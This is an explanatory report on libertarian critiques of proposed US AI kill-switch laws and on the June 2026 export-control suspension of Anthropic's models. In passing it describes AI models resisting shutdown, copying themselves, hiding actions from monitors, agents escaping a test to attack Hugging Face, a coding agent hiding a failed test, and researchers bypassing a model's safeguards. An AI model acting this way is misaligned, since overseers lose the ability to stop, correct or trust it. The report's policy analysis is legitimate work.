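# Libertarian objections to government control of private AI developers: power, regulatory capture and the record of state intervention

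## What is the dispute about, and who are the critics?

Libertarians who object to government control of artificial intelligence (AI) developers argue that officials should not decide which AI models private companies may build, sell or keep running. They hold that the state may use force only for narrow purposes, chiefly to protect people and property, and that anyone who wants to give it wider power must justify doing so. Libertarian writers made most of these arguments about telephones, television and the internet before they made them about chatbots. The dispute became prominent in Congress in 2026. In June the federal government used trade rules to force two AI models offline, and by the autumn members of both parties had proposed laws on shutting models down.

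A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Which models qualify changes every few months, so legislators look for measurable thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would cover firms that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and models whose training took at least $100 million of computing power, according to the technology news site The Next Web. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is the company that trains a frontier model and decides who may use it. A hospital that builds one of these models into its own software is a customer.

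A shutdown power is legal authority for an official to order a company to stop running or offering an AI model. A "kill switch" is the technical means of stopping a model, whoever decides to use it. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to install a kill switch but let them decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican and the Senate's best-known libertarian, still blocked the bill on 16 September, asking whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill would require a kill switch and also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to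 Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

### Degrees of control

People who support or oppose "AI regulation" often mean quite different measures. The lightest is disclosure, which leaves a developer free to act as long as it tells someone. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in late June 2026, would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

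Testing goes further, because outsiders examine the model themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, already tests models before launch under voluntary agreements with most frontier developers. Congress could make the tests compulsory without giving the testers a veto.

Pre-market approval gives the government a veto, because no company may sell the product until an official body has judged it acceptable. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines this way, and in the spring of 2026 some Trump administration officials talked of regulating AI "like an FDA drug". Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, attacked the idea in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). Testing can be hard to distinguish from approval. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers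 give the Energy Department detailed information about a frontier model before release, and the libertarian magazine Reason reads it as allowing the department to nationalise technology it judges too dangerous. Under de facto licensing, firms need official consent in practice although no law requires a licence.

Recall and shutdown apply to products already in use, while a ban applies to a whole class of activity, whatever any particular product has done. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced legislation to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and to pause advanced AI development. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also have a bill to halt data center construction until Congress passes certain protections (Free State Foundation, 2026).

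State ownership is the strongest measure, at least when the stake is large enough to steer the company. Sanders has called for the government to own half of the largest AI firms and hold seats on their boards, and President Trump has been exploring ways to give the public a financial stake. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), two Cato scholars, object in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* that the government would then be regulator, shareholder and policymaker at once, with a financial interest in the success of particular firms. They also point to the powers officials already have to write technical standards, choose what the government buys and administer export controls, which require government permission to send goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. In June, an export control led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for every user.

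### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics of these measures often make three claims in a single column without distinguishing them, though any one could be true and the others false.

One claim is that the power is excessive. In the Reason article *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, Ibrahim (2026) describes the House bill as a grant of "sweeping power". Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have left unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would stop and when its use would be justified. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump’s AI plan clears the field — then occupies it* warns Republicans that a later progressive administration will inherit whatever authority they create and turn it against them. The evidence that bears on this claim is the wording of statutes, the checks on an order,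 and what officials have done with similar authority before. That evidence would not settle all of the disagreement, because people differ over how much risk of abuse is worth accepting in exchange for protection.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or interest group deliberately acts to steer regulation toward its own benefit and away from the public's. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, a Cato paper, Inserra (2024) argues that many large AI companies have accepted rules that they can manage and that will keep out new competitors. Inserra allows that policymakers may not intend this result, though the companies' intent matters more for the definition. A rule that small firms cannot afford to follow favours large ones even if nobody planned it, but it counts as capture only if the large firms worked to get it. The evidence therefore has to include who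 lobbied for a rule as well as who gained from it.

The third claim is that state intervention in technology has usually made things worse. This is hard to test because no one can observe what would have happened without the intervention. Inserra notes that only three of the world's 50 largest technology companies are based in the European Union and blames heavy regulation. But Europe also has less venture capital than the United States and a market split among many languages, and a count of companies can't show how much each of these factors matters. Comparisons of similar products, places or periods under different rules provide better evidence.

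### Permissionless innovation and precaution

All three claims rest on a presumption about who has to prove what. Its best-known advocate is Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets and limited government. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer asks whether innovators must seek "the blessing of public officials" before they develop and deploy something new, or may experiment freely. Permissionless innovation is the view that new technology should be allowed by default and harms dealt with as they appear. Thierer contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*. He predicts that precaution will bring fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower growth.

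Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, applies the idea to AI. He starts from the premise that new technology has done much to raise living standards and that a country gets only as much of it as its laws allow. Every new technology also threatens an existing business. Those who stand to lose will use public policy to stop it if they can, and a requirement to ask permission gives them an easy way to do so. Thierer therefore argues that lawmakers should treat AI products as innocent until proven guilty.

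Thierer's main example is American communications. For most of the twentieth century, broadcasters and telephone companies needed licences, and competing with the telephone monopoly was usually illegal. In Thierer's account, federal policy on the airwaves stopped the DuMont network from becoming a national broadcaster in the 1950s, and viewers waited about 30 years for Fox to become the fourth network. Computing had no such regulator, so Steve Jobs and Bill Gates could sell a new machine or program without asking permission. But the two industries differed in more than their rules. A telephone network costs a great deal to build, which tends to favour a single large company even in a free market, while a computer firm could start small.

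The presumption has exceptions. Under Thierer's rule, as R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises it, experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", and targeted law should deal with specific abuses. Inserra accepts extreme caution for autonomous weapons able to wage war. A libertarian could therefore support strict control of some AI models if persuaded that the danger was concrete and near. Many advocates of regulation believe frontier models pose such a danger, so the dispute is partly about facts.

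Defenders of precaution say that Thierer describes it unfairly. In the book he portrays a mindset in which policy is "guided at every turn by fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios", words that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes with approval. In Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir define precaution more mildly, as considering possible future harms and acting without complete certainty. They accuse libertarians of making it sound like hostility to machines. They have a point, because precaution varies in degree. A duty to report accidents is precautionary in their sense, yet developers don't have to ask permission to comply with it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford goes further and calls the supposed trade-off between digital regulation and innovation a "false choice". The courtroom comparison is also imperfect, because a criminal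 court judges an act already committed, while the hard cases in AI concern harms that nobody has yet seen and that might be too large to remedy afterwards.

### The critics and their allies

The largest group of critics comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Jennifer Huddleston opposes state ownership and informal pressure on firms, Londoño opposes licensing, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier writes about the limits of shutdown authority. None of them asks the government to ignore AI. Londoño, for example, wants to keep CAISI's voluntary testing, arguing that it gives the public an independent check on companies' safety claims.

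R Street's position, as Thierer presents it, allows an even larger role for law. In testimony, Thierer (2025) urged Congress to act promptly on a national AI framework. Thierer has also listed laws that already apply to AI, including consumer protection, civil rights law, product defects law and the authority to recall products. Recall authority lets officials take a product off the market, so the dispute over shutdown orders is partly about what an official must show before issuing one.

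The Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group in Washington, wants stricter limits on government. It wants Congress to mostly prohibit the federal government from regulating AI and to ban subsidies and public-private partnerships, which it regards as a route to "cartelization". It considers the government's own use of AI, including for surveillance, a greater threat to liberty than anything private firms are doing. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, argues for light regulation. He works at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology.

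Rand Paul is harder to place. After blocking Kennedy's bill, he called it "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, which Kennedy rejected as further delay. A year earlier, Paul had also opposed a federal plan to block enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025). Someone who distrusts regulation can also distrust Washington's power to overrule the states, and libertarians disagree about that power.

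Some people oppose the same bills for other reasons. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, usually argues from competitiveness and economic benefit rather than a general suspicion of the state. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* objects mainly on security grounds, arguing that a compulsory off switch is a deliberate weak point that attackers will look for. It differs sharply from Cato in calling for mandatory red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, as well as stronger security requirements and clear rules on liability for harm.

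AI companies are a separate party to the dispute. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Other industry money goes into fighting regulation. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* accuses AI companies and their investors of lobbying heavily against regulation while hoping for federal bailouts and energy subsidies. Views on subsidies help distinguish companies from libertarians, since a consistent libertarian opposes subsidies and a company usually does not.

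### The opponents

Safety advocates are the most direct opponents, because they want the government to have the shutdown power that libertarians fear. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Connor Leahy of ControlAI, two advocacy groups, both endorsed the House bill. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network disputes that it would slow innovation. He compares it to the brakes that let a car go fast, arguing that customers will trust AI agents with more important work if somebody can stop them. Lieu answers the charge of excessive power by saying that the federal government already acted in June, using a trade rule never designed for AI emergencies and without defined thresholds or intermediate steps. On that view, a statute would set limits on a power that officials will otherwise improvise.

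Conservatives who distrust large technology firms disagree with the libertarians for different reasons. In *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute calls the libertarian policy "do nothing" and says that a few companies already control the leading models, the largest datasets and the computing needed to compete. "Do nothing" is a poor description, given what Londoño and Thierer would keep. Thayer's stronger point is that private firms can also hold dangerous power, including power over what people read and believe, and that weak regulation let social media companies entrench themselves.

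Progressives also distrust the firms but conclude, more radically, that the public should control them, as in Sanders's plan for 50% public ownership. Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, and Marcus, a psychologist who writes on AI, make a more moderate argument. They argue that self-regulation has repeatedly failed and that leaving the industry without oversight would only invite more lobbying to keep accountability weak. This makes the risk of capture a reason to regulate, since companies can spend money to prevent rules as readily as to shape them.

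Public opinion is closer to the opponents' view. In a September 2026 poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite, six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. Congress has moved less. After Paul's objection, Kennedy, whose party holds the Senate, told Fox News there was "no appetite in my caucus" to act.

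## What would a shutdown law let the government do?

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require AI developers to keep a kill switch and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but a voter could support that requirement and still oppose giving the secretary the power to order a shutdown.

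### Which companies and which models

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets one test for the model and another for the company. The computing power used to develop the model must cost more than $100 million at going U.S. cloud computing prices. The company must run such a model, or a system that incorporates one, and offer it to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

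The words "a system that incorporates" extend the law beyond developers. A software firm that builds another company's model into its own product could be covered if the product earns enough. But the revenue test would exempt a start-up in its first year of sales, however capable its model was. The phrase "such technology" is also ambiguous. If it means one particular model, the newest models would be exempt for their first months on sale because they earned nothing the year before. A regulator would probably read the phrase as covering a whole product line, but a company's lawyers might not.

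The Secretary could close these gaps without going back to Congress. The Secretary must update the definitions of both the companies and the models by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The bill lists factors to consider, including the cost to small businesses, the model's capabilities and its bearing on cyber and biological weapons, along with any other factor the Secretary finds relevant. It sets no minimum for the $100 million and $500 million figures, so a later Secretary could halve them. This flexibility makes some sense, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed sum would soon describe the wrong models. Agencies must also normally publish a proposed rule and take comments, and courts can strike down a badly reasoned one. Still, anyone who supports the bill because it covers only a few giant firms is relying on future officials to keep it that way.

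### What counts as an incident

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- **Interference with a shutdown:** sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered model.
- **Serious harm:** conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
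- **Concealment:** the model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- **Loss of control:** the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples in the bill include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the learned numbers that someone with enough hardware could copy and run.

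Serious harm is the only trigger that requires anyone to have been hurt, which news reports have tended to omit. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the power as applying when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm", which is much narrower than the bill's text.

The definition of loss of control is especially loose. It sets no threshold of seriousness, and its examples follow the word "including", so other behavior could also qualify. Suppose an airline's AI customer-service agent starts offering forbidden refunds because they end conversations quickly. Under a literal reading of the definition, the agent is pursuing an unintended goal. Similarly, a programming agent that hides a failed test from the software monitoring it has concealed an action. Either case could give a Secretary the legal basis for an order, even though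 most people would not consider it an emergency.

The drafters could reasonably argue that a model may evade its monitor well before it hurts anyone, and that an emergency power officials could use only after ten deaths would often come too late. On that view, the triggers should be sensitive and the law should limit what officials may do after one is met. The bill could still have required a risk of serious harm where no harm has yet occurred.

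All four kinds exclude events in red-teaming "or other structured testing". This exclusion may matter more than the sponsors intended. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which prompted the bill, began in a test. The Secretary could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents that have broken out of one are no longer in it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court would have to settle the point. The article adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the attack used a model that OpenAI had not released. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the attacker combined that model with one of OpenAI's GPT models.

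The June export controls also seem to fall outside the bill's emergency power. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call, they followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A newly discovered weakness is not obviously any of the four kinds of incident. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both events, yet the emergency power might cover neither, which is odd for a supposedly sweeping law.

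### One order from start to finish

The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that protects computer networks. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither would have a veto. The bill does not specify how strong the evidence of an incident must be.

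An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It may require the company to stop inference (running the trained model to produce answers), cut off users, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down. The text introduces these options with "may include", so an order could require something else, such as slowing the model. Lieu's office describes a graduated framework that runs from a slowdown to a full shutdown. Under the text, the Secretary must consider such a framework when writing the rules but need not adopt it.

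Suppose the bill were law and the Secretary issued an order at noon on Monday 1 March 2027. The deadlines would run as follows.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, noon | The order takes effect. As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users and confirm that it has complied. |
| Wednesday 3 March, noon | The company's time to ask the Secretary to reconsider runs out. Asking does not suspend the order. |
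| Monday 8 March | If the company asked at the last moment, the Secretary's five days to reply end. Silence counts as refusal. |
| Friday 30 April | The company's 60 days to petition the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit end. |

The model could therefore be offline for a week before the company had even a refusal from the official who shut it down. Counting silence as refusal partly protects the company. The D.C. Circuit ordinarily makes a party that has asked an agency to reconsider wait for the answer before suing, so without the five-day limit the department could keep the case out of court by never replying. The bill also appears to let a company skip the Secretary and petition the court on the first day, which might be faster. Appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they hear a challenge, and the bill doesn't remove that power. But it sets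 the court no deadline, and judges often defer to the executive when officials invoke an emergency.

Under the bill, only the company that receives the order has the right to petition. A hospital or bank that has built its work around the model gets a notice but no appeal of its own. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about business continuity. The bill partly addresses it by requiring the Secretary, when writing the annual rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. It does not require the Secretary to consider these when issuing an actual order.

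Fines come after a hearing within the department. A company that breaks the ordinary rules, for example by failing to maintain a working switch or to report an incident within 15 days, faces up to $2 million for each day of the violation. The maximum for violating the emergency provisions is $20 million a day, so ten days of defiance could cost:

10 days × $20 million = $200 million

For the smallest company under the law, $200 million is two-fifths of a year's revenue from the technology. Such a company earns about $1.4 million a day from it, so the maximum daily fine is roughly 15 times its daily revenue. The fine would matter less to a much larger company. If a model brings in more than $7.3 billion a year, its daily revenue exceeds the maximum daily fine. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to issue its own order, and few companies would defy a judge. The Secretary must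 take good faith, culpability and previous violations into account, so the total fine could be lower than $200 million. Minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovery don't count.

### How well the critics describe it

Klaassen and Frazier complain that lawmakers have left unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would stop and when. This bill, though, names the official who would use it and lists the main actions an order can require. Their complaint about when it could be used is much stronger, because two of the bill's four kinds of incident could describe fairly ordinary software failures.

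Ibrahim's phrase "sweeping power" also needs qualifying. Officials could use the emergency power only after an incident, whereas pre-market approval would require none. They could not use it simply because a model seemed too capable or a new release worried the White House. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, likewise describes an order as coming after a serious incident "has occurred". A Secretary who shut down a model over some unwanted refunds would also have trouble persuading a court that the response was proportionate.

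The most serious gap is that the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one. In the example above, a company that found and repaired the fault in May would have missed both deadlines. It could still write to the Secretary, but the bill would not oblige the Secretary to answer. If an order lapsed after, say, 30 days unless the department justified it again, the government would keep its emergency power and officials would have to review the evidence again. Safety advocates would seem to lose nothing by accepting that change.

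The bill also provides for little review by Congress. The Secretary must send Congress a report on the incident and the actions ordered, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and gives Congress no special means of ending an order. Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto. The public might learn even less, since the bill exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from federal and state disclosure laws. Companies have trade secrets to protect, but the exemption would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified.

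A less noticed provision requires the company to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risking an incident, a violation of law or a violation of the company's own terms of service. An emergency order may include such a suspension, but the text is unclear on whether the Secretary could also demand one at other times or whether the company must only be capable of it. Terms of service are private contracts, and they often forbid things that are legal. A libertarian who worries about officials pressuring companies to silence people has more reason to object to this clause than to the shutdown power, because a shutdown would affect everyone and be impossible to hide.

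### Would the switch work, and could it backfire?

Some opponents object to the switch no matter who controls it. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. The CyberScoop article made the case more soberly, comparing the switch to the Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while keeping keys that would let investigators listen in. Within about a year, the researcher Matt Blaze had found a way to defeat the government's access, and the plan later collapsed. Security engineers concluded that it is hard to limit a deliberate way into a system to the people it is meant for.

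The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the government would have held the Clipper keys, while under the House bill the company keeps the switch and an official sends it an order. Companies that run models on their own servers can already take them offline, as Anthropic did in June, so a law requiring them to keep that ability need not give attackers a new way in. The danger grows if the rules require one standard mechanism, because a single flaw could then let an attacker or a dishonest employee stop several companies' models at once, along with any hospital or power company that depended on them. The bill moves slightly toward a standard mechanism by requiring CISA to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days. Rules that specified the result and left the design to each company would reduce the risk but not remove it, since any fast and reliable off switch is worth attacking.

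A model might also resist shutdown. Semafor reports that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, cites models' attempts to escape shutdown in controlled tests as a reason for the law. Such resistance shows why someone should be able to stop a model, but it also means that a legal duty to have a switch doesn't guarantee the switch will work. The bill requires no regular test of the switch. It provides for an audit after a company confirms that it has carried out an order, so a fault might not be found until the switch is needed.

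Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and no kill switch would let the developer stop them. Rep. Ted Lieu replies, in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), that advanced closed-weight models, which companies keep on servers they control, are "already doing" unauthorised hacks. The switch would work on those models. A law can be worth having even if it covers only part of a danger, and Lieu's reply holds as long as the most dangerous models stay on company servers.

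Critics can fairly respond that the burden would fall on the firms easiest to control. The Logic reports Silicon Valley's argument that any slowdown imposed on American AI would just help Chinese developers. An order against an American service would not affect copies of a Chinese model running in a customer's own data center. The bill also leaves open what happens when a company sells access to a model and publishes its weights as well. The company would have to be able to "shut down such technology", and the text does not limit that duty to copies the company controls. A strict rule could effectively ban large companies from publishing weights, a major restriction that Congress would never have voted on directly.

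### Bills that leave the switch with the company

California's legislature had dealt with this problem two years earlier. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. The bill defined a full shutdown to cover only models and modified versions that the developer controlled, so a company would not have automatically broken the law by publishing weights. It also would have let a state agency revise the computing-power threshold for covered models, but it kept a minimum training cost of $100 million. The House bill has no such minimum.

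SB 1047 gave no official an emergency power to order a shutdown. The state attorney general could have sued a developer and asked a judge for an injunction, so a court would have ruled before the shutdown rather than after it. This process is slower and might be too slow in a real emergency, but it answers much of the objection to executive power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to the thresholds in the House bill.

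Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is simpler still. It would apply to anyone selling an advanced model in the United States, according to Kennedy's description, reported by The Express Tribune. Kennedy tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that any senator can block by objecting, and Rand Paul objected on 16 September 2026.

Paul's stated reasons for blocking the bill had little to do with government shutdown orders, which it would not have authorised. He argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad technical requirements, and warned that the bill's language might eventually reach search engines and medical software, according to News Facts Network's *Rand Paul Blocks Kennedy’s AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill in Senate* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*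 reports that he also warned that hasty action could kill innovation. Paul wanted Congress to hear from people in the industry before any vote, according to WFMD. Kennedy had presented the bill as a narrow safeguard and admitted to not having all the answers.

Paul's example of doctors building kill switches into prescription software does not fit the House bill well, because a medical practice would not meet the revenue test, though it could lose a tool that depended on somebody else's model. The worry about search engines fits better, since a large search company that built a covered model into its service could easily pass the $500 million mark. Clear thresholds would answer part of Paul's objection, but not the view that Congress should wait until it knows more. Nor would leaving the switch under private control satisfy every libertarian, as Paul's stand shows, because a duty to build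 one is still a government mandate.

Neither federal bill has become law. Kennedy can still take the Senate bill through committee, but the day before Paul's objection, senators were already saying that none of the chamber's AI bills was moving, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. The House bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, Broadband Breakfast reports. Lieu wants the House to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Any bill that has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Lieu would do so from a stronger position, since House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and take control of the chamber in January.

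## What happened when Washington forced two AI models offline in June 2026?

In June 2026 a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models worldwide. The department used export-control law, which Congress wrote mainly for goods and technical know-how, and needed none of the powers in the House bill. Both models were available again within three weeks, but libertarians still cite the episode as proof that officials abuse loosely defined powers, and safety advocates as proof that Congress should write a proper law.

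### The quarrel with the Pentagon

The government and Anthropic were already fighting. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon then sought to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk". Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work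 in AI Feud* (2026).

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon bar a supplier's product from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. R Street notes that no American company had received one before. Libertarians have no obvious objection to a government declining to buy something, since any customer may do that. But Hegseth's order went further, because a contractor that used Claude only for its own payroll would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

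Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case, though it agreed the case should be decided quickly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Both lawsuits were still open when Anthropic released its new models.

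### A voluntary review

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models to cover, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. R Street reports that Trump dropped an earlier plan, which had allowed 90 days, after industry leaders argued that it would slow American AI relative to China.

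Nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause means only that the section creates no licensing power, though critics later treated it as a promise that Washington broke within ten days. A later clause preserves every authority that agencies already hold by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, and another gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. The order therefore reassured developers politically but gave them no legal protection.

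### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that about 24 hours of scrambling followed.

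The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic immediately needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The letter gave no specifics about the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

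*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how a second letter from Lutnick on 26 June let approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised the government wider early access to future models, staff for joint research and a significant amount of computing power. It described these promises partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, but it made them while a government order kept its newest products off the market. No published rule limited what Commerce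 could accept in exchange for lifting such an order.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export-control system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS normally announces in public rules which items need a licence, but it can also write privately to a single company to say that a particular kind of transaction now needs one. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, without the public comment that a rule would usually require. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

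The letter could reach people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which applies when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco without U.S. permanent residence opens a file of controlled chip designs, this counts as an export to Canada, even though the file never left California.

The deemed-export rule probably covers an Anthropic engineer who can open a model's weights, but it fits an ordinary customer badly, because the customer receives only answers and never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has classed cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. In 2016 the bureau also said that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The rule even leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled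 person can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a practice known as distillation that Anthropic has itself complained about. But if the possibility of laborious copying doesn't turn object code into a release, it is hard to see why it should do so for a chatbot's replies. The House seems to have doubted Commerce's authority too. In January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Courts give little weight to what one chamber believed about existing law, but the bill would have had much less purpose if Commerce already held the power.

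Rozenshtein (2026), who had backed Anthropic in the Pentagon case, called the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He suggested that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, for instance if they contained the information needed to develop hacking tools that the regulations cover. That theory looked weaker four days after the order, when Bloomberg published the letter. The letter named the two models as the controlled items and did not mention particular answers. It also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality, including Canadians.

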